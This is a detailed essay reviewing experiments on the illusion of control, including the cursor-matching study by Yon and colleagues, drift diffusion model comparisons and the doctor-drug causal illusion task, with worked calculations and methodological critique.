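If the hand and the dot both traced perfect circles, each taking exactly two seconds, and the dot ran a tenth of a second late, the moment-by-moment correlation between their positions would be 0.95. With a delay of a fifth of a second, it would be 0.81. Real laps also differ in width, speed and smoothness.

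The researchers then fitted a logistic function to each participant's answers. This is an S-shaped curve that turns the correlation r on a trial into a probability of answering "yes":

P(yes) = 1 / (1 + e^−(β₀ + β₁r))

The slope, β₁, measures how strongly the correlation affects a person's answers. The intercept, β₀, raises or lowers the probability of "yes" at every correlation. Across participants, the average slope was 19.58 and the average intercept was −17.79.

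With these averages, a correlation of 0.90 gives β₀ + β₁r = −17.79 + 19.58 × 0.90 = −0.17, which corresponds to a probability of 1/(1 + e^0.17), or 46%.

| Correlation between hand and dot | Lateness of the dot in the idealised case | Probability of reporting control |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.20 seconds | 11% |
| 0.90 | 0.14 seconds | 46% |
| 0.95 | 0.10 seconds | 69% |
| 1.00 | none | 86% |

The odds of a "yes" are even at a correlation of about 0.91 (17.79/19.58). The answer changes from a fairly confident "no" to a fairly confident "yes" within a narrow range of good matches.

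The table does not describe any actual participant. The reported effect size for the slope implies a standard deviation of about 12, so some people gave the match far more weight than others. A curve drawn from average coefficients also differs from the average of people's curves. For example, if one person has a slope of 10 and an intercept of −9, and another has a slope of 30 and an intercept of −27, then at a correlation of 0.80 they report control 27% and 5% of the time, which averages 16%. The curve with their average coefficients gives 12%.

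People were more likely to claim control falsely when the replayed path happened to resemble their own movement. Yon and colleagues tested this by fitting the curves again using only the trials without control, and the slope was still reliably positive. They left out the control trials because those would make the curve rise even if people's false alarms had nothing to do with the match. On control trials, the dot follows the hand, so the correlation is as high as it can be, and people say "yes" to 88% of them.

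However, the slope may not reflect perception alone. In *Psychophysical reverse correlation reflects both sensory and decision-making processes*, Okazawa, Sha and colleagues (2018) found that the weights in such analyses depend partly on how people reach a decision, for example on how much evidence they require, as well as on what they perceive. In the cursor task, one participant might compare hand and dot throughout the two seconds, while another decides in the first half-second and ignores the rest. A correlation over the whole trial would predict the second person's answers less well, so her slope would be lower even if her senses were just as sharp.

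Vision researchers often learn more from the method because they measure several features of each image. In *How do (perceptual) distracters distract?*, for instance, the experimenters measured the strength of the pattern at each orientation separately, so they could work out which orientations influenced people's choices. Yon and colleagues summarised each trial in a single number, so their analysis shows that people tracked the match, but it does not show whether they relied on the timing, the width of the circle or its wobbles.

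### What counts as chance when both paths are circles

People usually think of a chance match as a coincidence between unrelated things, such as a gambler's lucky charm and a win. The button-and-light task involves the same kind of coincidence. In *Superstition predicts perception of illusory control*, for example, most people thought pressing the button had a moderate effect on a light it did not influence.

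In the cursor task, the hand and the replayed dot started at about the same moment and moved around the same ring in the same direction at about the same speed. Trials did not count if either strayed outside the ring. The replay had no causal link to the participant's current movement, so the match was a chance correlation, but the instructions had already made the two paths alike. Chance determined only the remaining differences, such as whether the replayed lap was slightly faster or wider than the current one. On the average curve, a false alarm rate of 36% corresponds to a correlation of about 0.88, which suggests that people were often choosing between a very good match and a perfect one.

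This design produced enough false alarms to analyse. If the computer had moved the dot at random, people would rarely have mistaken its movement for their own. But the design also makes the result harder to extend to gambling, because participants saw two seconds of continuous evidence and answered straight away, while a gambler with a lucky charm has to remember a small number of wins and losses spread over weeks.

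Participants' expectations about how an uncontrolled dot would move also matter. A woman who expected the computer to move the dot in some way of its own would reasonably take a dot circling almost in time with her hand as strong evidence of control. Once she realised that the computer's laps looked much like her own, the same match would be weaker evidence. People who underestimated how closely a replay could match their movements would claim control too often, even if they didn't think highly of their own powers. Whether their answers would be rational depends on how much they could have known about the replays.

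### The negative intercept

Yon and colleagues argue that the grandiosity hypothesis strongly predicts a positive intercept, since people would tend to claim control whatever the evidence. They found a negative intercept, which at first sight counts heavily against grandiosity.

The intercept test is weaker than it looks because the intercept describes responses at a correlation of zero. On the average curve, a participant would claim control of a dot whose path was uncorrelated with her hand movements about once in 53 million trials. Even a conceited person would almost never claim control of such a dot. A participant with the average slope might need a correlation of only 0.80 to be as likely to say "yes" as "no". In trials without control where the correlation was 0.88, she would claim control 83% of the time. Yet her intercept would be −15.66, so by this test she would have no general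 bias towards claiming control.

The sign of the intercept also depends on which correlation counts as zero evidence. If we subtract 0.95 from each correlation, the average curve and its predictions stay the same, but the intercept becomes −17.79 + 19.58 × 0.95 = 0.81, which is positive. To find out whether people claim control more readily than they should, we would need to know the neutral correlation, the one equally likely to come from a control trial or a replay. That correlation is not zero in this task, because every path is the same circle.

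Yon and colleagues also concede that the negative value may not support strong conclusions, because the correlations were typically positive and participants probably believed they should often answer "no". They therefore turned to simulations and to drift diffusion models, with and without a built-in bias, for a better test.

### How far the result goes

Yon and colleagues offer the study only as a proof of concept. In *It’s not necessarily deluded to feel in control when you’re not*, an essay for general readers, Yon presents the illusion more boldly as a sign that people are "highly attuned to the world".

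People made false alarms partly because they paid attention to how well the cursor matched their movement, and partly because they could not tell a good match from a perfect one. Imagine a participant whose curve is twice as steep as the average, but who is still equally likely to claim or deny control at a correlation of 0.91. At a correlation of 0.88, she would claim control on 25% of trials instead of 36%, and she would recognise real control 97% of the time instead of 86%. If her standard for a match stays the same, greater sensitivity would give her fewer illusions on most replays, and more only on those that match her movement better than 0.91.

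The paper also leaves open how much the bias depends on participants having control on half of the trials. If control trials were more common, people might reasonably claim control more often, but those who think they should give a fair number of "no" answers might hold back. The experiment used only one proportion, so it cannot separate these influences. Everyday situations may involve much more real control than this, as when someone moves her own hand, or none, as with a lottery.

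Yon and colleagues also suggest checking whether people who act more often have stronger illusions simply because they encounter more chance matches. Their cursor task could not test this because participants moved on every trial.

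## Can a model without built-in bias produce the illusion?

Yon and colleagues tried to show that the illusion can arise in someone with no general bias toward claiming control. They simulated answers from each participant's logistic curve and compared two models of how a decision unfolds over time.

### Simulated answers

For each participant, Yon and colleagues drew 300 random pairs of hand movements and dot paths from her real trials and calculated how closely each pair matched. They used her curve to convert these matches into a false alarm rate, and took the curve's value at a perfect correlation of 1 as the hit rate. The simulated answers had an average c of −0.22, reliably below zero (p = .015), compared with −0.71 for the real answers. The researchers concluded that curves with no bias independent of the evidence can still generate the illusion.

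The simulated bias is in the right direction but less than a third the size of the real one. It is about half of the −0.41 that the standard formula gives for the average hit and false alarm rates. The shortfall may have arisen because the random pairs matched less well than the real replays did. For example, a participant who watched the dot might have sped up or slowed down to stay with it, and random pairing would lose that adjustment. Grandiosity need not explain the shortfall, because the researchers had fitted the curves to the participants' own answers, so the curves already included any general readiness to say "yes".

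But if the curves already include the readiness to say "yes", the simulation cannot show that the readiness is absent. For example, one participant in the previous section has the average slope but is as likely to say "yes" as "no" at a correlation of only 0.80. With replays at a correlation of 0.88, her simulated c would be −1.50, even though her negative intercept counts as a sign that she has no general bias.

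There is a better reason to think that an unbiased person would lean towards "yes" in this task. On control trials the dot always follows the hand, so the felt match varies only because the senses are noisy. On replay trials it also varies because some replays match better than others. Suppose that the felt match on control trials follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of one unit, and that on replay trials it is two units lower on average with twice the standard deviation. The cut-off that gives the most correct answers is then 1.24 units below the average control trial. Someone who uses it reports control on 89% of control trials and 35% of replays, which gives a c of −0.43.

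I chose these numbers for illustration, but they are close to the participants' 88% and 36%. A person who wants only to be right and has no opinion of her own powers can therefore show a clear bias by the standard measure. Whether the real participants were like this depends on how much the replays varied and how precisely people perceived the match.

### How the drift diffusion model works

For the second test, Yon and colleagues used the drift diffusion model, which explains both which of two answers people give and how long they take. Wiecki, Sofer and Frank (2013), in *HDDM*, describe it as a noisy build-up of evidence. A running total starts at a point z, between 0 and an upper boundary a. From moment to moment, the total changes by a steady amount, the drift v, plus random noise. The person answers "yes" if the total reaches a and "no" if it reaches 0. The response time is the time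 the total takes to reach either boundary, plus a fixed time for perceiving the stimulus and pressing the button.

The drift reflects the evidence, so in the cursor task a close match should push the total up and a poor match should push it down. The distance between the boundaries, a, reflects caution, since a person with a larger a needs more evidence before she answers. The start point, z, reflects any leaning she has before the evidence arrives, and is neutral when it is half of a.

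If the noise has a standard deviation of 1, the probability of answering "yes" is

P(yes) = (1 − e^(−2vz)) / (1 − e^(−2va))

Suppose that on a typical replay v = −0.5, a = 2 and z = 1. The evidence points towards "no", but noise sometimes carries the total to the upper boundary first. The formula gives a false alarm rate of (1 − e^1)/(1 − e^2), or 27%. With time in seconds, the average decision takes 0.92 seconds. A more cautious person with boundaries 3 apart, who also starts in the middle, has a false alarm rate of 18% but takes 1.9 seconds on average.

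### The sensitive agent and the grandiose agent

Yon and colleagues built two versions of this model. In the "sensitive agent", the drift on each trial without control depended on how closely the dot happened to match the hand. The "grandiose agent" was the same, except that its start point could also move towards "yes" or "no". The researchers reasoned that if people have a general tendency to claim control, their start point should lie closer to the "yes" boundary.

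They fitted both models with HDDM, a toolbox that estimates group and individual values together. They then had each model simulate 3,000 decisions per trial and averaged these to get two simulated false alarm rates for each participant.

In the sensitive agent, the drift rose with the correlation, with an average weight of 2.02. A lower c means a stronger illusion, and participants with larger weights tended to have a lower c (r = −0.585). This accounts for about a third of the differences in illusion strength between participants.

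Finally, the researchers used the simulated false alarm rates to predict each participant's c. The sensitive agent's rates accounted for 66.5% of the differences between participants. Adding the grandiose agent's rates raised this to 66.9%, an improvement that could easily be due to chance (p = .455). Yon and colleagues concluded that the simpler model explained the illusion well and that adding a bias independent of the evidence did not improve the explanation.

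### Two biases that look alike

The conclusion assumes that a bias would appear in the start point. But a bias can also affect how a person reads the evidence, by adding a constant amount to her drift on every trial, whatever the match. Researchers call this a drift bias. We can add both biases to the invented replay trial above.

| | Drift v | Start point z | False alarms | Average time for "yes" | Average time for "no" |
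|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No bias | −0.5 | 1.0 | 27% | 0.92 s | 0.92 s |
| Start point moved towards "yes" | −0.5 | 1.3 | 42% | 0.70 s | 1.09 s |
| Constant of 0.3 added to the drift | −0.2 | 1.0 | 40% | 0.99 s | 0.99 s |

The last two people give almost identical answers, but their response times differ. The one with the shifted start point claims control quickly and denies it slowly, while the other is equally quick at both.

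*Choice history biases subsequent evidence accumulation* (Urai, de Gee and colleagues, 2019) explains how response times can help distinguish a head start toward one choice from a drift bias. A head start matters most early in a decision, so it mostly biases fast choices, while a drift bias accumulates along with the evidence and so affects slow choices too. The paper recommends sorting trials by response time and checking how biased the choices are in each group.

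### Did the sensitive agent have a hidden bias?

Yon and colleagues describe the sensitive agent's drift as "v ~ correlation". In the toolbox they used, this formula does more than it appears to. According to its manual, HDDM's *Code subject responses*, a regression on the drift adds an intercept as well as a slope. When 李浣嘉 (2022), in *Problems with within-subject HDDM regression*, asked about this on the toolbox's forum, Nadja Ging-Jehli of Brown University replied that the intercept is there unless the user suppresses it. In that case the drift on each trial would be

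v = b₀ + b₁r

where r is the correlation between hand and dot, and b₀ is a constant that does not depend on the match.

The main text does not mention b₀, but the results are hard to explain without it or something equivalent. If the drift were 2.02 times the correlation, it would be positive on nearly every trial, because the correlations were typically positive. An agent starting midway between the boundaries would then claim control on more than half of the replays, but participants did so on only 36%. The researchers may instead have rescaled the correlations so that zero meant an average match, which would have the same effect as adding an intercept.

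This matters because of what happens to the formula when the start point is midway. It simplifies to

P(yes) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(b₀ + b₁r)))

which is the logistic curve again, with an intercept of a × b₀ and a slope of a × b₁. As far as the answers go, the sensitive agent is therefore the same model as before, and it has the same weakness. A person whose drift turns positive at a correlation of 0.80 claims control much more readily than one whose drift turns positive at 0.91. Yet both start exactly midway, so both count as sensitive agents with no bias.

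The hidden constant also makes the correlation of −0.585 harder to interpret. Suppose that all participants shared a b₀ of −2.1, with a = 2. At a correlation of 0.88, participants with a weight of 2.02 would claim control 34% of the time, and those with a weight of 2.5 would claim it 55% of the time. At a poor match of 0.60, the figures would be 14% and 23%. Participants with larger weights would claim control more often at every positive correlation, so the weight partly reflects a general readiness to claim control. This would not necessarily be true if b₀ varied between participants.

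A smaller problem is that the toolbox estimates each person's weight partly from everyone else's answers, so the 48 weights are not independent. HDDM warns against using such estimates in conventional significance tests, and the p-value for this correlation comes from such a test.

### Why the second model had little to add

The regression with the two sets of simulated rates has two more problems. First, the 66.5% is less impressive than it looks. Half of c comes from the participant's false alarm rate, and the researchers had fitted the models to the same answers that produced that rate. If two people both have a hit rate of 88% but have false alarm rates of 20% and 60%, their c values are −0.17 and −0.71. Any model flexible enough to reproduce each person's false alarm rate will predict a good part of c, whatever caused the false alarms.

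The other is that both models may reproduce the false alarm rates equally well, even if only one of them is right. For example, a participant who really has a grandiose start point, with v = −0.5 and z = 1.3, would make 42% false alarms. The grandiose agent can reproduce her rate exactly, but so can the sensitive agent, by keeping z at 1 and setting her average drift at −0.17. If this happened for most of the 48 participants, the second set of simulated rates would be close to a copy of the first, and adding it to the regression could not improve the prediction. The p-value of .455 is therefore what one would expect whether nobody had a shifted start point or many people did.

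In practice the copy would not be perfect, because the toolbox fits response times along with the answers. The sensitive agent would predict that this participant is equally fast at "yes" and "no", when she is faster at "yes", so the fit would be a compromise. But the regression compared only the false alarm rates and left out the response times, which could have distinguished the models.

The grandiose agent's estimate of where people started, and its uncertainty, would have been a more direct test for a shifted start point. An estimate close to the middle, with little uncertainty, would have been good evidence against this kind of grandiosity. The main text reports the weight on the correlation but not the start point.

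### Where biases usually act

A bias in the drift would matter less if people's general leanings usually affected the start point, but in several recent experiments they affected the drift instead, or both.

In *Humans strategically shift decision bias by flexibly adjusting sensory evidence accumulation* (2019), which Yon and colleagues cite, Kloosterman, de Gee and colleagues changed how willing people were to say "yes". Sixteen people watched a rapid stream of line patterns and pressed a button when a square appeared. In some blocks, the experimenters told participants to catch as many squares as possible and fined them for misses. In the cautious blocks, they told participants to press only when certain and fined them for false alarms. Average c was 0.73 in the cautious blocks and −0.13 in the others.

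The researchers then asked which bias explained the change. For 15 of the 16 people, a model in which the drift bias changed fitted better than one in which the start point changed, although both looked about equally good when the researchers plotted them against the response times. The estimated drift bias was about zero in the cautious blocks and 2.08 in the others. If a flattering belief makes people more willing to report control in the way that these instructions made them more willing to report squares, a test of the start point alone would measure the wrong bias.

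Urai and colleagues found something similar in six experiments on a different bias, the tendency to repeat or avoid one's previous answer. How often people repeated their answers was related to their drift bias but not to their start point. Diaz, Pisauro and colleagues (2024), in *Prior probability biases perceptual choices by modulating the accumulation rate*, told people how likely the next blurred picture was to show a face or a car. They estimated the quality of the evidence on each trial from recordings of brain activity, and found that the cue mainly changed the drift. Earlier studies that used only answers and response times had often attributed such effects to the start point.

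Even if the cursor task showed a drift bias towards control, that bias could, like a negative c, come from either perception or belief. Some researchers have treated a drift bias as a sign that people perceive the stimulus differently, and a start-point shift as a sign that they merely prefer one answer. Chen and Rahnev tested this in *Signatures proposed to index perceptual effects emerge in a purely cognitive task*, where 85 people saw a number and guessed which of two bell curves it came from, one centred on 120 and the other on 140. The task left nothing to misperceive, yet cues about which curve was more likely, or would pay more, moved both the start point and the drift.

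### What a decisive comparison would need

Leaving out a parameter that matters can reverse a test's result, not just weaken the test. In *Misspecified models create the appearance of adaptive control during value-based choice*, Ritz, Frömer and Shenhav reanalysed an experiment in which people had 750 milliseconds to choose between two bundles of prizes. The original researchers had fitted a drift diffusion model and found that people set their boundaries closer together when the choice was hard. Ritz and colleagues noticed that this model predicted the wrong pattern of response times. When they let the boundaries close in as the deadline approached, and made other changes to suit the task, the fit improved greatly, and the boundaries for hard choices were, if anything, further apart. They also fitted the original model to artificial choices, generated with boundaries that never adjusted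 to difficulty, and it still gave closer boundaries for hard choices.

Algermissen (2021), in *Conceptual interpretation drift intercept*, describes a case closer to the cursor task. He compared a model with different start points for rewards and punishments against one with different drifts. The comparison seemed to favor the start-point model when the drift included a constant common to both conditions, and the drift model when it didn't. These results were preliminary, but they show that which model is favored may depend on a constant that readers might not know is there.

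For the cursor task, a fair comparison would start with four models, with a bias in the start point, the drift, both or neither. To look for a drift bias, researchers could work out the neutral correlation, given how precisely people feel the match, and then check whether people's drift turned positive below it. They would also need to fit the models to both replays and trials with control, because a general readiness to claim control should show up in both.

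The response times would have to reflect the decision. In the experiment by Yon and colleagues, people could answer only after watching the dot for two seconds. If a participant had made up her mind after one second, the time she took to press a button would be weak evidence of her start point. Yon and colleagues argue that the build-up of evidence depends on how the mind represents it and can continue after the movement has ended. Urai and colleagues also found that the model fits well in tasks where the experimenter sets the viewing time, possibly because people set themselves boundaries anyway. It would still be safer to let people answer as soon as they were sure, and check whether each model predicted the fast and slow answers correctly.

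Researchers should also test whether the comparison can detect grandiosity when it is present. They could simulate 48 participants with a known shift in the start point, run the same analysis on the simulated data, and see how often the grandiose agent improved the prediction. Wiecki and colleagues recommended this kind of check when they introduced the toolbox. Ritz and colleagues ran one with 40 artificial datasets per model and found that their own method favoured the more complex models, though by far less than the differences in the real data. Fitting the models to half of each participant's trials and predicting the other half would also help, since the models would be scored only on trials they had not been fitted to.

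Yon and colleagues published their data with the paper, so others could run the simulation check and fit a model with an explicit drift bias without testing new participants.

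## Do chance pairings explain the illusion when people press buttons?

In the cursor experiment, people moved on every trial and judged each movement immediately. Most experiments on the illusion of control use a slower task, like the button and the light, in which people judge their influence only once, after a series of trials. In this task, a chance pairing is an outcome that follows an action but would have happened anyway, like a light that was about to come on when someone pressed the button. If such pairings are enough to produce the illusion, the sensitivity hypothesis applies well beyond the cursor experiment.

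### The task and its two regularities

Matute, Blanco and colleagues (2015), in *Illusions of causality*, review their group's experiments with the most common version of the task. A participant plays a doctor and goes through the records of 40 or 50 imaginary patients. Some take a new drug, others don't, and each then recovers or stays ill. In the active version the participant decides who gets the drug, and in the passive version she only watches. At the end she rates how well the drug works, usually from 0 to 100. The experimenters make recovery equally likely with and without the drug, so ΔP and the correct rating are both zero.

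Barberia, Vadillo and Rodríguez-Ferreiro (2019), in *Persistence of Causal Illusions After Extensive Training*, used the following mix of 48 patients.

| | Recovered | Did not recover |
|---|---|---|
| Took the drug | 27 | 9 |
| Did not take the drug | 9 | 3 |

In both rows, three-quarters of the patients recover. But 27 of the 48 took the drug and got better, and anyone who notices those patients more than the others will think the drug works.

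People give higher ratings in this task when the outcome occurs more often, as they did in the light-bulb experiment by Tobias-Webb and colleagues. *Inducing illusory control ensures persistence when rewards fade and when others outperform us* (2020) also used a light bulb, and the frequency of the light accounted for about 14% of the variation in ratings in one experiment and 49% in another.

Ratings also rise when people act more often or see the potential cause more often. The illusion is stronger when patients take the drug 75% of the time than when they take it 25% of the time, and strongest when both the drug and recovery are common. Neither frequency changes ΔP, so neither should affect a correct judgment of the drug.

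Matute and colleagues think both regularities help quack remedies survive. Back pain often clears up by itself, and alternative practitioners provide 40% of primary care for it in the United States. People also take many of these remedies every few hours, so most improvements follow a dose.

### Trying to succeed and trying to find out

Matute (1996), in *Illusion of Control*, asked why some laboratories found the illusion while others found accurate judgements. Researchers who found the illusion had usually told people to obtain the outcome, whereas those who found accurate judgements had told people to work out how much control they had. Matute gave both instructions in one experiment, in which outcomes came regardless of what people did. Those trying to obtain the outcome responded at almost every opportunity and developed a strong illusion. Those told to behave scientifically responded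 about half the time and judged their control accurately. Reed (2015) adds that the people who worked for outcomes gave higher ratings when more outcomes arrived.

Matute argues that people who nearly always act do not learn that the outcome would have come just as often if they had done nothing. But the instructions may have changed more than how often people acted, since someone told to be scientific may also think harder about her results.

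Another experiment changed how often people acted, but without instructing them to be scientific. Matute and colleagues describe a version of the doctor task in which the useless drug always had side effects for one group of participants and never did for another. The group whose drug had no side effects gave it more often and believed in it more. The researchers suggest that believing in a remedy leads people to use it more, which in turn strengthens the belief.

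Because of this circle, the correlations between pressing and claimed control in the studies by Presson and by Tobias-Webb and colleagues do not show which came first. Yarritu, Matute and Vadillo (2014) avoided the problem by limiting how many doses of the drug participants could give. According to a Mapping Ignorance article on the study, participants saw 100 patients, 80% of whom recovered whether or not they got the drug. Half of the participants who made the decisions had seven doses for every ten patients, and the other half had three. Each decision-maker had a partner in the next cubicle who only watched the same patients on a copy of the screen, and the decision-makers knew someone was watching.

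The watchers rated the drug much as the people they watched did, although only the decision-makers should have shown the illusion if it protects self-esteem. Both groups believed in the drug more when seven patients in ten received it than when three did. A watcher's belief could not have affected how often patients took the drug, so here the frequency must have influenced the belief. An earlier experiment found a stronger illusion when the potential cause was the participant's own behaviour, but its report did not say how often people acted, and people with something to gain may have acted more.

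This is good evidence that the illusion does not require a flattering belief about oneself, but weaker evidence that such beliefs never contribute. Participants played a doctor in a computer game and judged how well an imaginary drug worked, so they had little pride at stake if it failed. Matute and colleagues accept that personal involvement may have some effect of its own.

### A learning rule that makes the same mistake

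Matute's group and others have explained the illusion with a model of learning that Rescorla and Wagner published in 1972. The model describes how an animal or a person comes to associate a cue, such as a drug or a button press, with an outcome. Each cue has an associative strength V, which changes after every trial on which the cue is present:

ΔV = αβ(λ − ΣV)

Here λ is 1 if the outcome occurred and 0 if it did not. The prediction is ΣV, the total strength of all the cues present, and the error is λ − ΣV. The constants α and β set how fast learning goes. The model also assumes a background cue, which represents everything present on every trial and competes with the drug for credit.

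We can follow four patients using the constants from Barberia and colleagues' simulations, where αβ is 0.24 for the drug and 0.12 for the background.

| Patient | Prediction | Error | Drug's strength afterwards | Background's strength afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Drug, recovery | 0 | 1.00 | 0.24 | 0.12 |
| 2. Drug, recovery | 0.36 | 0.64 | 0.39 | 0.20 |
| 3. No drug, recovery | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.39 | 0.29 |
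| 4. Drug, no recovery | 0.69 | −0.69 | 0.23 | 0.21 |

Two of the three treated patients recovered, and so did the only untreated one, so ΔP for these four patients is −0.33. Yet the drug's strength is still positive after the fourth patient, because it rose quickly with the first two recoveries. With more patients, the background gains strength from recoveries without the drug, until it predicts recovery at the true rate of 75%. The drug's strength then falls to zero, because the background alone accounts for the recovery rate.

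In the simulations, the early error is largest when both the drug and recovery are common, as it is with people. The model produces the illusion without any belief about personal control, and in the model the illusion is a stage in learning that passes with enough experience.

### Six times as many patients

Barberia and colleagues tested whether the illusion passes. They had 150 psychology students watch patients in the proportions shown in the first table above and predict whether each one would recover. Half of the students rated the drug after 48 patients, and the other half after 288. If the model is right, the second group should have given lower ratings.

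Average ratings barely differed with length of training (by about 0.05 standard deviations), and the students who had seen 288 patients rated the drug at 55 out of 100. The data were about five times more probable if the length of training made no difference than if it did. The researchers had planned to keep recruiting until this ratio reached ten or they had 150 people, so the evidence is moderate and a small decline is still possible. Adjusting the model does little to explain these ratings. If people learn at different speeds from recoveries and failures, the model can end up with wrong ratings when the drug has some effect, but it still ends at zero when the drug has none.

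The students' predictions suggest that they were still learning after the first 48 patients. They predicted recovery for 50% of the untreated patients among the first 48, and for 73% among the last 48 of the 288. For treated patients, the figure rose only from 82% to 86%. The students had therefore learned that people usually recover without the drug, but they still believed in the drug as much as before.

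After 288 patients, participants estimated that 72 in 100 new patients would recover with the drug and 58 without it, which implies a ΔP of 0.14. Even if "effective" means the share of patients who recover because of the drug among those who would not recover without it, the estimates give only 14 in 42, or a third. A rating of 55 is well above both figures, so people do not seem to arrive at their ratings by comparing the two rates, even when they can report both.

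Ratings did fall in one condition, when students answered the same questions repeatedly. The students who rated the drug after 48 patients did so again after every further 48. By the end they rated it at 44, which is still a large illusion but lower than the 55 given by those who had answered only once. Barberia and colleagues suggest that the questions about treated and untreated patients drew attention to the comparison between them. In research on stereotypes, an illusory correlation also faded with long training when the experimenters asked for ratings every few trials, but persisted when they asked only at the end. The evidence from Barberia and colleagues' comparison is fairly weak, since the data were only about three times more probable if the repeated questions made a difference than if they did not.

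In an active version of the task, an earlier team found that the illusion was, if anything, stronger after 100 trials than after 50. But their participants tended to give the drug more often as they went on, which would strengthen the illusion on its own.

### What frequent outcomes change

Frequent outcomes might make people worse at telling real influence from none, or readier to report it. Allan, Hannah and colleagues (2008) used signal detection theory to separate these possibilities in *The Psychophysics of Contingency Assessment*. The usual task yields only a rating or two per person, so they sped it up. People watched a stream of frames in which a blue square did or did not appear, with or without a red circle above it. A stream of 80 frames lasted about 16 seconds and had a ΔP between 0 and 0.6. Viewers then said whether the link between square and circle was weak or strong.

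Four people each judged 2,800 streams over 20 sessions. The circle appeared in 30% of frames in half the sessions and in 70% in the other half. For each person, the researchers plotted how often she said "strong" against ΔP. The steepness of this curve measures how well she distinguishes different contingencies, as d′ does for control and no control. The ΔP at which she says "strong" half the time is her criterion, which corresponds to c. For three of the four people, the frequency of the circle moved the criterion and hardly affected the steepness. Allan and colleagues concluded that outcome frequency mainly changes the criterion, as they had found in an earlier study of people's predictions on single trials.

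Nobody has a flattering belief about whether blue squares go with red circles, so the shift in criterion need not reflect the general readiness to claim control that the grandiosity hypothesis requires. Frequent circles could produce the same shift by making every link look a little stronger, as with the Müller-Lyer lines in the study by Witt and colleagues. The data fit an account in which people count pairings of square and circle, since frequent circles add pairings at every level of ΔP.

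People also differ widely in how close a link must be before they call it strong. When 17 newcomers did one session of a similar task, their criteria ranged from about −0.08 to 0.85, averaging 0.51. The person with the lowest criterion was as likely as not to call a link strong when there was none, while the person with the highest required an almost perfect link.

### What people make of outcomes without the action

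People may give little weight to recoveries without the drug because they think those recoveries have another explanation. In *How do Participants Interpret Trials from Individual Cells in a Causal Illusion*, Lovibond, Chow and Lee (2023) showed participants 64 patients, in the same proportions as in Barberia and colleagues' experiment. Then 148 people rated the drug on a scale from −100 (it strongly prevented recovery) to 100 (it strongly caused it) and explained why they thought each kind of patient had recovered or not.

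More than half, 85 people, attributed the recoveries of treated patients to the drug alone. They readily gave other causes for the recoveries of untreated patients, such as a strong immune system, a milder illness or recovery "by themselves". When treated patients did not recover, 83 people blamed something other than the drug, such as a weak immune system. Many people therefore took recovery after treatment as evidence for the drug and explained away the results that counted against it.

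In a second experiment with 183 people, Lovibond and colleagues asked directly whether the cause people had named for untreated patients' recovery also explained why treated patients recovered. For one group of participants, 75% of the patients had received the drug, and for the other, 50% had.

| Why treated patients recovered | Average rating when 75% took the drug | Average rating when 50% took the drug |
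|---|---|---|
| Mostly the drug | 52 (21 people) | 40 (20 people) |
| Partly the drug, partly the other cause | 37 (51 people) | 30 (45 people) |
| Mostly the other cause | 13 (12 people) | 0 (32 people) |

People who attributed recoveries in treated and untreated patients to the same cause had a weak illusion or none. They were more common when half of the patients went untreated (33% compared with 14%). Action frequency may therefore affect the illusion partly because people who see more outcomes without the action are more likely to notice that whatever caused those outcomes could also have caused the rest. But people explained the recoveries after rating the drug, so their ratings may have influenced their explanations instead. Someone who had just rated it 60 might have felt obliged to credit it with the recoveries.

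Lovibond and colleagues also question whether zero is the right answer. ΔP measures influence only if the other causes are equally common with and without the action. Suppose the woman at the crossing presses a working button except on mornings when somebody else has already pressed it. The signal then comes just as promptly on the mornings when she doesn't press, so ΔP is zero even though the button works. In the doctor task, nobody had told participants that chance decided who got the drug, so they could not rule out that untreated patients were less ill. Lovibond and colleagues argue only that such a simple task cannot prove these participants wrong. They do not claim that the participants reasoned well, and think it likely that people underestimate other causes.

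### Are chance correlations enough?

Barberia and colleagues and Lovibond and colleagues fixed the number of patients of each kind in their experiments. By the time participants rated the drug, they had seen exactly the same recovery rate with the drug as without it. The illusion therefore appeared even though there was no chance correlation over the whole series. Participants may have remembered only some of the patients, and those may have shown a correlation, but without some further bias it would have been negative as often as positive.

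In active tasks the correlation does vary by chance. If the outcome comes with probability p whatever a person does, and she acts on k of n trials, the ΔP she experiences has an average of zero and a standard deviation of

√[p(1 − p)(1/k + 1/(n − k))]

With 40 trials and an outcome that comes half the time, the figures are as follows.

| | Acts on 20 of 40 trials | Acts on 36 of 40 trials |
|---|---|---|
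| Average ΔP | 0 | 0 |
| Standard deviation of ΔP | 0.16 | 0.26 |
| Average if negative values count as zero | 0.06 | 0.11 |

Someone who acts on 36 of 40 trials has only four that show what happens when she doesn't, so her ΔP varies more widely, but in both directions. If people reported the ΔP they had experienced, some would overestimate their control and others would think they were preventing the outcome, but the average would be right. Chance correlations can explain why one person has a strong illusion and another has none, but not why people as a group lean towards claiming control.

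A scale that starts at zero turns this scatter into an average rating above zero, because people with negative correlations can answer only "none". According to *Unidirectional rating scales overestimate the illusory causation phenomenon*, such a scale may also discourage people from giving the correct answer, since it lies at the end of the scale. On a scale from 0 to 100, the first effect would add about 6 points for the person who acts half the time and 11 for the other (last row of the table), whereas Barberia and colleagues' students gave ratings of 44 to 55. Lovibond and colleagues used a scale that also allowed negative ratings, and the average rating in their first experiment was still 24 in one group and 30 in the other.

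The cut-off scale also does not match the two regularities. The formula gives the same standard deviation whether an outcome occurs 25% or 75% of the time, so ratings should be equally high for both, but they are much higher for the frequent outcome. The standard deviation is also the same whether people act on 30% or 70% of the trials. In the study by Yarritu and colleagues, with 100 patients and an 80% recovery rate, it is 0.09 in either case, yet belief in the drug was stronger in the group with more doses.

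Giving extra weight to joint occurrences, where the action and outcome happen together, explains the illusion better. Barberia and colleagues describe a rule on which people compare the trials that support a link (action with outcome, and neither) with those that count against it (one without the other), giving each of the four kinds of trial its own weight. A meta-analysis found that the data fitted best when joint occurrences had the most weight, followed by actions without the outcome, outcomes without the action, and trials with neither. To illustrate, we can use weights of 4, 3, 2 and 1, subtract the weighted evidence against a link from the weighted evidence for it, and divide by the weighted total. For 48 trials with a ΔP of exactly zero, this gives these scores.

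| | Acts on 24 of 48 trials | Acts on 36 of 48 trials |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome comes 50% of the time | 0 | 0.08 |
| Outcome comes 75% of the time | 0.18 | 0.42 |

The score rises with how often people act and how often the outcome occurs, and it is highest when both are frequent, as people's ratings are. It depends on the proportions of the four kinds of trial, not on the number of trials, so it would be the same after 288 patients as after 48. A simpler rule, which gives more weight to the outcome rate with the action than to the rate without it, also predicts that the illusion lasts and that it grows when outcomes are frequent. However, it doesn't predict the effect of acting often, because acting more doesn't change either rate on average.

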